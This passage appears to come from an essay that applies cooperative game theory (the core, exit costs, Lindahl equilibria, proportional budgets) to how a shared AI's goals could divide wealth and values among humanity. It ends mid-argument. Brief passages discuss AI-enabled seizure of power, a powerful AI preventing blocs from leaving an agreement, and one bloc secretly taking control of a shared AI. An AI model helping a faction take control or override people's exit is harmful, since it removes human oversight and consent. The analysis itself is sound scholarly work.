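Dan would do much better under other rules. If each leaver took an equal share of the machines, he would get about 5. Sharing skills as well would hardly change this, so Roemer's capitalist and socialist rules would give nearly the same result. Majority voting would also help him. With incomes of 9.9 for Clara and 0.1 for Dan, the 50% tax in Aumann and Kurz's model would leave her with 7.45 and him with 2.55, and nearly all of Dan's income would come from his vote.

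But a vote matters only if the majority can enforce its decision. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and much of the military, and so make it easier for a few people to seize power. If rebellion limits the people who set the rules, as in Guimaraes and Sheedy's model, that limit would also weaken as rulers stopped needing soldiers. Workers would lose their ability to strike at about the same time.

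Dan might also depend on generosity. Bostrom considers a future so rich that one person owns a thousand galaxies, and calculates that a gift of 0.1% would provide every living person with 10 solar systems. Such gifts are consistent with the theory of the core, because owners who want to give have no reason to leave. But Bostrom isn't sure that people's philanthropic habits would survive such a change, and some people want to be richer than others no matter how much everyone has.

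### Threat advantage and justice

None of this settles who ought to get what, and John Rawls thought that bargaining strength could not settle it either. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he writes that neither political deals nor calculations of society's overall benefit may override the rights people have as a matter of justice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later book in which Rawls argues that a fair agreement has to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society. Rawls rejects giving to people "according to their threat advantage", and mentions political power, wealth and native endowments alongside it.

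On this view, Clara's ability to leave with 9 machines is no reason for her to have 9 units. Rawls's *difference principle* allows inequality only where it benefits the worst-off. If the total is fixed at 10, Clara and Dan each get 5. But if Clara could raise the total to 16 and would do so only for a larger share, 9 for her and 7 for Dan would be better than 5 each, because Dan would gain 2.

Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings fairly and passed them on voluntarily, whatever pattern results. If Clara made her machines or bought them honestly, taking 4 of them for Dan violates her rights. Nozick's utopia is a framework within which people may found, join and leave communities. A community can redistribute as much as it wants among people who choose to live in it, but it can't make them stay.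 This is close to requiring an allocation in the core, but for moral reasons rather than for stability. Nozick would still ask how Clara got her machines. Developers trained today's AI models on text and images by a huge number of people, most of whom never agreed to it, so it isn't obvious that the developers acquired their models fairly.

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), took a position between the two. He thought morality is what rational people would agree to in a bargain, and that a perfectly competitive market needs no further moral constraint. But nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by leaving others worse off than those others would have been without them. So Clara may threaten to stop cooperating with Dan, but neither may threaten to attack the other. Gauthier would therefore reject the threats that produce the 50% tax, since a majority that seizes a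 minority's income makes the minority worse off. Rawls would object to relying on either kind of threat. Gauthier also thought society could take the extra income people earn merely because what they own is scarce, if they would have supplied it for less. Much of the income from AI might be of that kind, if chips and electricity remain scarce.

Gauthier also had a practical argument for excluding force. In his story, masters free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service. Both sides gain, because the slaves are no longer coerced and the masters no longer pay for whips and guards. But the former slaves soon ask why they should keep the promise when nobody is forcing them to, and they stop serving.

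## When leaving is costly or impossible

In the convergence theorems, any gain, however small, is enough reason for a coalition to leave. In practice, a group that left a shared AI would have to organise itself, replace the AI and perhaps accept a worse one. An *exit cost* is the welfare a coalition loses merely by leaving. Even a low exit cost can keep coalitions from leaving, because they often gain much less by escaping a transfer than the transfer is worth.

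### The gain from escaping a transfer

In the two-type economy with utility $\sqrt{xy}$ and a very large population, half As and half Bs, the market gives everybody a utility of ½. Suppose an AI's target instead gives each A ½ − ε and each B ½ + ε.

Take a coalition in which a share ½ + *t* of the members are As. Its members can reach an average utility of $\sqrt{(\tfrac12+t)(\tfrac12-t)}$ on their own, while the target gives them an average of ½ − 2ε*t*. By leaving, they gain

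$$\sqrt{\tfrac14 - t^2} - \tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon t$$

per member, which is about $2\varepsilon t - t^2$ when *t* is small. The coalition saves $2\varepsilon t$ by supporting fewer Bs. It loses about $t^2$ because its mix of goods is unbalanced. The gain is largest when $t = \varepsilon/\sqrt{1+4\varepsilon^2}$, which is almost exactly ε. The best coalition is therefore about a share ½ + ε of As, and each member gains

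$$\frac{\sqrt{1+4\varepsilon^2}-1}{2} \approx \varepsilon^2.$$

For example, if ε is 0.05, the target takes 10% of what each A would get in the market. The best coalition has about 550 As for every 450 Bs. A coalition of 1,000 people in that ratio gets a total of 495 from the target and could get 497.5 on its own, a gain of 0.0025 per person, or 0.5% of average welfare. The As can't do better by leaving without any Bs, because their utility would be zero without the Bs' good.

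If leaving costs each member more than this, nobody leaves. When the exit cost is a fraction *c* of average welfare, the largest stable transfer is a fraction $\sqrt{2c+c^2}$ of what each giver would get in the market:

| Exit cost | Largest stable transfer |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 46% |

The same exit cost would protect a transfer from the Bs to the As just as well. If the Bs started out poor, a 1% exit cost would protect a transfer of 14% of what they have to richer people.

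### Fines, fixed costs and approximate cores

Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013), in *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*, treat exit costs as a tax on leaving. An outside authority might impose the tax, or it might represent a group's reluctance to leave for a small gain. They distinguish a flat charge per coalition, a charge in proportion to what the coalition can earn, and a charge per member. They also consider the risk that some members of a breakaway coalition drop out, which lowers what it can expect to earn. The alternative to a tax is a subsidy, paid only if everybody stays. A shared AI that was 1% more productive than any breakaway AI would have much the same effect as a 1% exit cost.

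The difference between a flat charge and a charge per member matters for AI because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose average welfare is worth \$10,000 a year. Under the 10% transfer, the best coalition gains about \$50 per member per year. Eleven people would gain \$550 a year in total, too little to pay for an AI, while a hundred million would gain \$5 billion a year, which might be enough. Fixed costs therefore stop the tiny coalitions that can block in Aumann's continuum, but they do little to stop a large country or an alliance.

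Limiting the size of coalitions would not protect a transfer either. The HET Website discusses a limit of 150 people, about as many as anthropologists think anyone can know well. Such a limit enlarges the core of a small economy. It changes nothing in an economy with a continuum of agents, by Schmeidler's theorem, and M. Ali Khan showed in 1974 that it changes little in a large finite economy.

Economists first studied approximate stability because some economies have no core allocations. Shapley and Shubik (1966), in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, found that an economy with enough people has an outcome no coalition can profitably upset, even if people dislike mixtures of goods. Wooders (1983), in *The Epsilon Core of a Large Replica Game*, used a core in which a coalition leaves only if every member gains more than a fixed amount.

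In one of Wooders's examples, people can produce only in pairs, and each member of a pair produces one unit. A group of 101 people therefore produces 100 units. Any two people who get less than 2 units between them would do better to leave and work as a pair, and no division of the 100 units gives every pair that much, so the core is empty. But if everyone shares equally, each person gets 0.990, and a pair that left would gain only 0.0099 each. An exit cost of 0.01 per person is enough to keep everyone in, and with more people an even smaller cost is enough.

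Exit costs are much less useful under majority rule. A bare majority that can take everything can roughly double its members' equal shares, so deterring it would require an exit cost of about one full share per member.

### How much people need one another

Exit costs protect much smaller transfers when there is only one good. Clara can leave alone with all 9 of her loaves, so an exit cost of 1% of her loaves protects a transfer to Dan of only 1%. Leaving is harder for the As because they need Bs to trade with, and every B they leave behind makes their own good less useful.

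The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one good can replace another. It is 0 if people need the two goods in fixed proportions, 1 for $\sqrt{xy}$, and infinite if the goods are interchangeable. We can vary it while keeping the market outcome at ½ for everyone, by using the utility function

$$\left(\frac{x^{\rho}+y^{\rho}}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

with an elasticity of $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. The leavers' gain is then about $\sigma\varepsilon^2$, as long as σε is small. An exit cost of 1% of average welfare protects the following transfers:

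| Elasticity of substitution | Largest stable transfer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| ½ | 20% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 4.6% |
| Infinite | 1% |

In these economies, redistribution is safer the more people need one another. This is not a general theorem, because it comes from a worked example with two equally large groups that have the same tastes, where a coalition can divide its total utility in any way. If the givers and receivers owned the same goods in the same proportions, the givers could leave as easily as Clara, no matter how much they needed both goods.

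The As might stand for people who own machines and the Bs for people who can only work. Most machines need workers today, but an AI that could do the workers' jobs would raise the elasticity. The transfer that a 1% exit cost protects would then fall from around 14% towards 1%. Wages would probably fall too, so workers would need a larger transfer while exit costs protected a smaller one.

When an AI can do Dan's job at a cost of 0.1, Clara can make 9.9 of the 10 units without him. With an exit cost of 1%, the target could give Dan about 0.2. An equal split would be stable only if leaving cost Clara about half of what she can produce alone.

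Owners might still need one another. If one country had most of the chip factories and another had most of the cheap energy, neither could do well alone, and transfers between them could be quite safe. AI would then make it harder to redistribute from owners to workers, but not among owners.

### Groups that build their own AI

How hard it would be for a group to leave a shared AI depends partly on how easily the group can replace it. Conitzer and colleagues think having several AIs can be good. They compare the situation to a group of friends choosing a restaurant. If the friends disagree strongly, splitting up may be better than making a minority eat somewhere they really don't like. Each country could train a system on its own citizens' feedback, or designers could collect everyone's feedback first and then look for groups of people who agree.

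Conitzer and colleagues also warn against splitting, which may divide people unnecessarily and may not fit existing institutions. The United States government, for example, might want one system for decisions that affect all its citizens, and adopting two would be like splitting the country. Several AIs would also have to deal with one another, and they might come into conflict if their goals differed. They suggest it might be best to avoid AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely.

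Some groups have already built AI for themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the code. Neither group had to stop using other people's AI, so they avoided some of the losses that leaving entirely would bring.

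A breakaway group may not need to train a model from scratch, because it could start from an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

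These estimates might be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

We can turn a delay into a rough exit cost. If better AI raises welfare by 4% a year, a group that is three months behind is about 1% worse off than if it had stayed. In the two-type economy, that is enough to protect a 14% transfer. If AI raised welfare by 40% a year, the same delay would leave the group about 8% worse off and protect a transfer of about 39%. So a constant delay is a stronger deterrent to leaving when progress is faster.

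But today's gaps reflect a world where many companies compete and some publish their models. If everyone joined a single project, there might be no research outside it, and a group that left after ten years could be years behind. The gap would be much smaller if the group could take a copy of the shared model or if the project published its weights. Leavers would need chips to run any model, so their exit cost would also depend on the withdrawal rule. Governments can affect how far behind leavers would be. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

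### When leavers and stayers can hurt each other

So far, what a coalition gets by leaving has depended only on its own members and what they own. This would not be true if rival AIs could harm each other's users or expose everyone to the same accidents. Shubik and Wooders (1983), in *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies*, recall Shapley and Shubik's 1969 finding that an economy in which people can harm one another may have no core.

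In Shapley and Shubik's example, people have to leave their garbage in somebody's yard. If three neighbours have one bag each, any two can dump their bags on the third and end up with only the third's bag between them. Whatever the neighbours agree on, some pair will have at least two of the three bags and would do better by joining to dump their own bags on the third. A group that left a shared AI to build a faster and more dangerous one would be doing something similar if it kept the benefits while everyone bore the risk.

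The definition of the core also becomes ambiguous, because what a coalition gets now depends on how the others react, and each assumption about their reaction gives a different core. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, list the usual assumptions: the leavers may expect everyone else to do them as much harm as possible, to break up into individuals, or to stay together as one group.

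Suppose three firms with no production costs sell a good whose price is 1 minus their total output. Together they can earn 0.25, or 0.083 each. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, the firm that left earns 0.111, so it gains by leaving. If the other two also split up, each firm earns only 0.0625, so it loses by leaving. No division of 0.25 can give all three firms 0.111, so the core is empty if leavers expect the others to stay together. Similarly, *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) proves that, in a game between firms, a stable division always exists if leavers expect the others to split up, but none exists if they expect the others to stay together and there are very many firms.

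A firm that leaves a cartel wants the others to stay together because they will keep the price high. A country that left a shared AI might also want the others to stay together if they were spending a lot on preventing accidents, since it would be safer without paying. But if it expected a conflict, a united group would be more dangerous to it than a divided one. So whether a threat to stay united would discourage members from leaving depends on what they would gain or lose from the others' cooperation.

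Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that leavers assign probabilities to the ways others might regroup, since there are too many to work through. Even ten people can divide into groups in 115,975 ways. In the example with three firms, a firm stays as long as it thinks the chance that the others will stick together is below 43%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos show that when all players are alike and leavers benefit from cooperation among outsiders, the equal split can remain stable as the number of players grows, provided leavers come to expect less of that cooperation. This is plausible because larger groups find it harder to coordinate.

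*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) points out that the core is large if groups leave only when they would gain no matter what the others did. For AI, this would mean that cautious groups would accept nearly any target if those who stayed could use the shared AI to do catastrophic harm. The target would be stable because people were afraid to leave, so its stability would not be evidence that it served them well.

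At the other extreme, no arrangement may be stable. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, give an example with three people in which the first most wants to pair with the third, the third with the second, and the second with the first. Whichever pair forms, one of its members and the person left out would rather pair with each other. Three states choosing partners for a joint AI could keep switching in the same way, at least if they judged each move only by its immediate result.

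### Before and after launch

An AI that could enforce an agreement would change when the agreement has to be stable. In *Cooperation with Externalities and Uncertainty*, Habis and Csercsik model people who make an agreement before they know how things will turn out, and coalitions can break away before or after they find out. A binding agreement only has to survive the first stage, but a non-binding one has to be stable in every situation that might arise, because people will also leave later whenever that suits them. Habis and Csercsik apply this to electricity networks, where generators and consumers have to agree in advance on what to do if a power line fails.

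Suppose two blocs of countries are trying to build advanced AI, which will produce 10 units. Each bloc has an even chance of winning, and the winner will get 9 units and the loser 1. If utility is the logarithm of what a bloc receives, each bloc values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 3 units. Both would therefore prefer to agree on 5 each, and either would accept any guaranteed share above 3. But once they know who has won, the winner could leave the agreement and take 9. Unless something binds the winner, the agreement will collapse, and since both blocs can foresee this, they are left with the gamble.

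A powerful AI could enforce the agreement after launch by stopping the winning bloc from withdrawing its data centres or training a rival, so that bloc would have to accept 5. The core would then matter only before launch, when neither bloc would know whether it was going to give or receive, so it would allow far more redistribution.

The blocs would have to trust the AI, though. Suppose one fears the other will secretly take control and leave it with 0.01. With logarithmic utility, it would join only if it thought the chance of this was below about 8%. A takeover would be just as permanent as an agreed division, since the AI would prevent the losing bloc from leaving. After launch, almost any division would be stable, whether or not anybody had agreed to it.

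The power to leave before launch is also concentrated in a few governments and companies, which could refuse to supply chips, energy or engineers, or build a rival system. They are the atoms of this economy, and most of the eight billion principals have nothing comparable to withhold. So an agreement that needs to be stable only before launch would have to satisfy the builders, and everyone else would depend on what the builders chose to promise.

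Leaving may become harder after launch even if nobody forbids it. If the shared AI kept improving and nobody else could keep up, replacing it would become harder every year. Groups that expected this would have a reason to leave early, so the arrangement could be least stable just before and just after launch. Children born later would never have had a chance to refuse, and people who changed their minds after launch would have missed theirs. This is a reason to let groups leave, even if it makes the arrangement somewhat less stable.

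An enforcer could also let groups leave and run their own AIs, but charge them for it. In the two-type economy, a charge of 0.5% of average welfare would be enough to protect a 10% transfer. If the owners of the machines didn't need anyone else, the charge would have to be as large as the transfer.

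## When everyone shares a single AI target

The convergence theorems assume that all goods are like a loaf of bread, which Dan can't eat if Clara does. But much of a humanity-wide target consists of *public goods*, which everybody shares. The target sets a single policy for all eight billion people on how much risk the AI takes, what it refuses to do no matter who asks, how much weight it gives to animals or people not yet born, and what research it does for everyone's benefit.

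Rules can be public goods, just as national defence and parks are. Basile, Graziano and Pesce (2010), in *Mixed Markets with Public Goods*, count legal systems, property rights and tax systems among the "public projects" their model covers. Bhowmik (2025), in *Characterizations of equilibrium allocations in an economy with public goods*, points out that people often rank such projects differently, so there may be no agreed sense in which one is greater or better than another. People would also rank an AI's rules differently, with some wanting a very cautious AI and others wanting faster progress.

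Not everything in a target is public in this sense. An AI could be blunt with one user and gentle with another without anyone else needing to care, but it can't take a 1% risk of catastrophe on behalf of one user and no risk on behalf of that user's neighbour.

### One amount, many prices

The standard model is from Foley's *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* (1970). People own private goods, which we can think of as money, and can turn them into a public good at a constant cost. Everyone enjoys the same amount *G* of the public good. A coalition that leaves has to produce its own public good from its members' private goods. As Conley notes in *Convergence Theorems on the Core of a Public Goods Economy* (1992), it can't free ride on what others produce. Applied to a shared AI, this means that a departing group loses the shared model and its research and has to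 pay for replacements.

In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, which the economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919, everyone gets the same amount but faces a different price, unlike in a market, where people buy different amounts at the same price. The personal prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at these prices everybody wants the same *G*.

Takahashi's *The Core Involving Public Goods Revisited* describes how a government could find the prices. The government announces what share of the cost each person will pay, asks how much of the public good they want, and raises the share of whoever asks for more. For example, suppose Anna values the good at $3 \ln G$, Ben values it at $\ln G$, and each unit costs 1. If each pays half, Anna wants 6 units and Ben wants 2. If Anna pays three quarters, they both want 4, so Anna pays 3 in total and Ben pays 1.

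The method depends on honest answers, unless the AI already knows what people want and doesn't have to ask. If Anna pretended to value the good at only $2 \ln G$, they would buy 3 units and she would pay 2. Her true benefit minus her payment would rise from 1.16 to 1.30.

To prove that an equilibrium exists, Foley imagined a separate copy of the public good for each person. Allouch (2010), in *A core-equilibrium convergence in a public goods economy*, explains that each person is the only buyer of their own copy, so the copies are private goods and the usual theorems about markets apply. Foley also showed that the equilibrium is efficient and in the core, provided that production has constant returns to scale. The proof resembles the one for markets. Suppose a coalition $S$ could produce an amount $G'$ and leave each member with $x_i'$ of the private good, and every member preferred this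 to the equilibrium. Each member must have been unable to afford it at their personal price $p_i$, so

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i' + \Big(\sum_{i \in S} p_i\Big) G' > \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i.$$

But everyone's personal prices are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the members' prices add up to at most 1. Producing $G'$ therefore costs the coalition at least as much as the second term, and the coalition can't afford its plan.

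### A core that does not shrink

The converse, that in a large economy only Lindahl equilibria remain in the core, is usually false. Suppose *n* identical people each get $\ln G$ from a public good that costs *G*, and each owns enough money to pay any of the amounts below. A coalition of *s* people does best by choosing the *G* that maximises $s \ln G - G$, which is $G = s$. So it can secure a total of

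$$s \ln s - s.$$

A group of any size therefore spends 1 per member, but each member of a bigger group gets more from the good. If everyone stays together, each person gets $\ln n$ from the good. The Lindahl price is $1/n$ per unit, so each person pays 1. If a share $x$ of the population leaves, its members each get $\ln (xn)$, which is lower by $-\ln x$. They still pay 1 each on average, so they gain by leaving only if the shared arrangement charges them more than $1 - \ln x$ each.

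The same condition also sets a minimum payment, because if a group pays too little, everybody else does better without it.

| Group's share of the population | Most it can pay per member | Least it can pay per member |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| A tenth | 3.30 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 5.61 | 0.005 |
| One in a thousand | 7.91 | 0.0005 |

None of these numbers depends on *n*. If Anna and Ben were the whole population, Anna could contribute anything from 0.31 to 1.69, and with four billion Annas and four billion Bens, each Anna could still contribute anything in that range. In the two-type trading economy, by contrast, the core's width fell from 1 to less than a ten-billionth. Takahashi uses diagrams to explain a 1976 result by Hukukane Nikaido that, for a class of preferences, copying a two-person economy with a public good removes nothing from the core. The reason, which goes back to Foley,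 is that a coalition loses what the people it leaves out would have contributed to the good, so it loses more the more people it leaves out.

Identical people can also pay very different amounts. Suppose we rank people from the highest payer to the lowest and charge the top share *q* the most it will accept, for every *q* at once. The top share *q* then pays a total of $q(1 - \ln q)$ per head of the whole population. Differentiating this gives the payment of the person at rank *q*, which is

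$$-\ln q.$$

Under this schedule, a tenth of the population pays more than 2.3 each and a tenth pays less than 0.11, however large the population is. The top tenth pays a third of the total cost. The schedule is in the core, as is the Lindahl equilibrium, in which everybody pays 1.

Debreu and Scarf's proof that identical people get identical bundles fails, because the coalition of the worst-off person of each type is now one person with a public good of size 1 instead of *n*. Schmeidler's result that small coalitions can do anything large ones can also fails, since the smallest coalitions are now the weakest. The core even grows in one respect, because the highest payer can pay up to $1 + \ln n$, which is 1.7 for two people and about 24 for eight billion.

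*The core and the Lindahl equilibrium of an economy* (Muench, 1972) gives an example with a continuum of people in which the core contains more than the Lindahl equilibria.

The core can fail to converge even when some people nearly run out of money, which nobody does in the logarithmic example. Buchholz and Peters (2007) show this in *The Edgeworth Conjecture in a Public Goods Economy* for identical people with symmetric Cobb-Douglas preferences, the type that Anna and Ben had for loaves and apples. Suppose everyone owns 1 unit of money and scores an outcome by multiplying the money they keep by *G*. In the Lindahl equilibrium everyone pays ½. The core also contains a schedule of payments spread evenly from almost 0 to almost 1. The highest payer keeps hardly any money but has a very large public good, and scores ¼, the most that person could get alone.

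### When the core does converge

Conley found two conditions under which the core converges to the Lindahl equilibria. Convergence here means that the proportion of people whose payments differ noticeably from their Lindahl payments goes to zero as the population grows.

The first condition is *asymptotic satiation*, which means that as the amount of the public good grows, people become willing to pay less and less to multiply it by any given factor. Conley's example is cable television. Someone with ten channels might pay a lot for ten more, but someone with a thousand would hardly care about another thousand. The logarithm and Cobb-Douglas preferences both fail this condition. With the logarithm, doubling *G* is always worth 0.69.

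Suppose instead that *G* is spending on safety, and that $e^{-G}$ is the chance of a disaster that would cost each person 1 unit. A thousand people acting alone would spend 6.9 units in total, and their spending and the remaining risk would together cost each of them 0.0079 units. So in the core, fewer than a thousand people in the world can bear a higher cost than that. The whole population would spend only about 23 units in total. A tenth of the population could still pay 94% of the bill without wanting to leave, but the core converges because the total bill is tiny relative to a population of eight billion.

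Conley's second condition, *strict nonsatiation*, is nearly the opposite. People want the public good so much that the amount of private goods they would give up for one more unit never falls towards zero. Almost everybody in a large enough population then spends almost everything on the public good, in the core as well as in the Lindahl equilibrium. Conley thinks this might describe members of utopian communities but not most people.

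Conley reports from a companion paper that the core *generically* doesn't converge, roughly meaning that it converges only for exceptional preferences. But Conley also thinks that people's preferences for many kinds of public goods are likely to satisfy asymptotic satiation, so convergence may be more common in practice than the mathematical result suggests.

Safety meets the first condition for core convergence if people value it separately from their money, because its benefit has an upper limit, since the chance of a disaster can't go below zero. But Foley's model also assumes that a thousand people can leave and buy safety for themselves. In practice, they would still be exposed to risks from everyone else's AI, however much they spent. For other parts of a target, such as research or the moral values the AI promotes, it isn't obvious that the benefit has an upper limit.

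### What a shared target can redistribute

When the core doesn't converge, the designer has much more freedom to choose a stable target than premise 5 implies. Suppose half the population are Claras, who each own 9 units of money, and half are Dans, who each own 1, and everyone multiplies the money they keep by *G* as before. In the Lindahl equilibrium, everybody pays half of what they own.

| | Clara pays | Dan pays | Clara keeps | Dan keeps |
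|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Dan | 4.95 | 0.05 | 4.05 | 0.95 |
| Lindahl equilibrium | 4.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Best for Clara | 4.05 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 0.05 |

All three outcomes, and everything between them, are in the core no matter how many Claras and Dans there are. Dan can keep almost twice as much as in the Lindahl equilibrium or only a tenth as much. Since all of these outcomes are stable, the result would depend on who designs the target and how the parties bargain.

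Dan can be excused from paying, but others can't be made to give him money as well, because the Claras would then do better to leave without the Dans. This limit matters most if the public part of a target is cheap. If it cost 1% of the world's income, excusing the poor from their share would not help them much, and any larger transfer would need a withdrawal rule or an exit cost to protect it.

This freedom covers the AI's values as well as who pays for them. In the logarithmic example, where everyone pays 1, suppose the AI has a setting between 0 and 1. Half the population want it at 0 and the other half want it at 1. Each person's loss is the distance between the actual setting and the one they want. Either half could leave and choose its own setting, but its members would lose 0.69 each because their public good would be half as large. So any setting between 0.31 and 0.69 is stable.

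Suppose people care less, and lose only 0.6 when the AI is entirely on the wrong setting. Then even a target that completely ignores half the population is stable. If they lose more than 1.39, no target is stable, whoever pays, and the two halves would do better with separate AIs.

Small groups are the least protected because their members lose the most by leaving. Each member would lose 2.3 if a tenth of the population left and 4.6 if 1% left, so smaller groups would put up with a target that violated their values much more seriously. A small group in a large market can protect itself by trading on its own at nearly the same terms, but a small group that shares a public good can't. An AI could therefore override a minority's deepest convictions and the minority would still be better off staying.

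### What leavers pay and what they keep

The results so far in this model depend on leavers paying the full cost of replacing what they lose. Basile and colleagues argue that this rule makes small coalitions weak and the core therefore large. They study a different rule, under which a coalition that leaves pays only a fixed share of the cost of any public project it chooses.

In the logarithmic example, suppose that any group can leave and have a public good of any size for its pro rata share of the cost, so that a tenth of the population would pay a tenth. That group would choose $G = n$, the same amount as before, at a cost of 1 per member. Any group paying more than 1 per member on average would therefore leave, so the only stable arrangement is for everybody to pay 1. A rule that assigned different cost shares would change the stable payments, just as changing the rule for Clara's machines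 changed the stable divisions. If a shared project let departing groups copy its model for a pro rata fee, the exact result for private goods would hold again, and so would its limits on redistribution.

At the other extreme, people who leave might still enjoy the public good without paying for it. If the shared AI discovers a vaccine and publishes the recipe, people outside the agreement can use it too. Suppose that leavers in the logarithmic example still enjoy the whole public good, and that the people who stay choose the best amount for themselves. One person who leaves saves 1 and loses almost nothing. If half the population leaves, the good shrinks by half and each leaver loses only 0.69. However payments are divided, the half that pays the most pays at least 1 each on average, so it gains by leaving and the core is empty.

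Members would then keep leaving the agreement. Even when only two are left, each would rather let the other pay. In the end one person buys 1 unit, and eight billion people share it. *Contributing or Free-Riding?* (Furusawa and Konishi, 2011) proposes a "free-riding-proof core" for problems like this, in which people choose whether to take part in providing a public good.

Most cases would lie between these extremes. If people who left still enjoyed a fraction φ of the benefit *G* without paying, anyone paying more than $-\ln \varphi$ would want to leave. When φ is 10%, nobody can pay more than 2.3, so the very unequal schedules are no longer stable. When φ is above 37%, even equal payments of 1 are too high. A shared AI project would be more stable if it kept its benefits for members, but that would make it less useful to the world. It is easy to restrict access to the model, harder to restrict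 scientific knowledge, and impossible to restrict the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

Free riding would be less of a problem if people valued contributing for its own sake. Allouch studies an economy where, once other people contribute enough, each person cares only about their private goods and their own contribution. A contribution then works like a private good, and the core converges again, to an equilibrium related to the Lindahl equilibrium. Some governments might support a shared AI partly for the prestige, but prestige seems unlikely to be their only concern.

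Those who leave can also harm others, as the neighbours with the garbage did, and a single public decision can harm many people. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, study choices such as where to put a landfill or a highway. They argue that the usual definitions of the core make no sense for such choices, because whatever a coalition chooses for itself also harms outsiders. They propose two replacements, and find that Lindahl equilibria, which are always fair in their model of public goods, can be unfair when the decision is harmful.

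Bergstrom and Rader, in *An economic approach to social choice*, conclude that the core becomes "too large" to be interesting when it is extended from economies to whole societies, and that under one common definition it may not contain any Lindahl equilibrium. The core does contain the Lindahl equilibria if coalitions have only limited power to harm outsiders. For AI, this would require an agreement on what people who leave may build, and it would have to bind people who had just left another agreement.

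### Many communities, many AIs

The results change again if small groups can provide the good nearly as well as large ones. Economists call a good *local* if it gets crowded and a group can exclude outsiders, as with a school or a swimming pool. In 1956 Charles Tiebout suggested that towns would then compete for residents by offering different mixes of services and taxes, and that people would reveal what they want by choosing where to live. *Anonymous Price Taking Equilibrium in Tiebout Economies with a Continuum of Agents* (Allouch, Conley and Wooders, 2007) proves a version of this. If relatively small groups can achieve almost all the gains from cooperation, the core allocations that treat identical people equally are exactly the outcomes of a market in which people pay a price to join a community. The price can depend on observable traits, such as skills, but not on private tastes.

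Crowding can come from disagreement as well as from a lack of space. Suppose that each additional member of a group makes its AI fit everyone slightly less well, at a cost of a millionth of a unit to every member. In the logarithmic example, the best group then has a million people, and the world would split into eight thousand groups. If some people paid more than 1, the million highest payers would be paying more than 1 on average, and they could leave and form a group of their own. So everyone pays exactly 1. (If the population didn't divide evenly into groups of a million, the people left over would cause trouble, as the odd one out did among Wooders's 101 people, but they would be a tiny fraction of the population.)

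*Edgeworth and Lindahl-Foley equilibria of a general equilibrium model* (Florenzano and del Mercato, 2006) restores the link between the core and Lindahl equilibria in a similar way. It assumes that people's enjoyment of a public good depends on the amount provided relative to the size of the group. If everybody in the example got $\ln (G/s)$ instead of $\ln G$, a group of any size could secure −1 per member. Small groups would lose nothing by leaving, and again nobody could pay more than 1 on average.

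Many community AIs might be local goods. The broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori serves people who want something most of the world doesn't. They would benefit little from a billion more users who speak other languages. A religious community that wanted an AI to follow its own teachings might even prefer to keep the group small. Such groups can choose their own values, unlike the minority that had to accept everyone else's.

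But if people can easily move between communities, rich people have no reason to stay in one that charges them more than their share. Payments of 1.69 by the Claras and 0.31 by the Dans, which are stable when everyone shares one AI, become unstable when a million people can do just as well on their own. The Dans' communities would have to pay for their own AIs and would probably get worse ones. A government could still subsidise them through taxes that people can't escape by switching to another AI.

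## Stable shared decisions when everyone holds an equal share

Voting theorists use a version of the core in which wealth plays no part. A coalition controls a share of a common budget equal to its share of the people, so 30% of the people can decide how to spend 30% of the money. This applies the equal-share withdrawal rule to things that everybody shares instead of to machines. Many cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, and theorists use this *proportional-share core* to judge whether a voting method is fair to groups. One could judge an AI's target in the same way if every principal had an equal claim on what the AI does.

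### Dividing a budget

Suppose an AI has 100 units of computing time for public research. 70% of people want all of it spent on project A, 30% want all of it spent on project B, and each person's utility is the amount spent on the project they want. An AI that maximised the sum of utilities would spend everything on A, because each unit moved from B to A benefits more people than it harms. But with equal shares, the 30% control 30 units and would do better by spending them on B, so they block this allocation.

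An AI that maximised Nash welfare, the product of utilities, would instead give A 70 units. With 100 people and $x$ units for A, the product is $x^{70}(100-x)^{30}$, which is largest when $x$ is 70. Each group then gets exactly what it could secure alone. To make all its members better off, a coalition with members from both groups would need more than 70 units for A and more than 30 for B, but there are only 100. Any other division gives one group less than it could secure alone, so this is the only division in the core.

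The general argument is short. Let $x$ be the allocation that maximises Nash welfare and let $y$ be any other way to spend the whole budget. A small step from $x$ towards $y$ can't raise the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, which implies that

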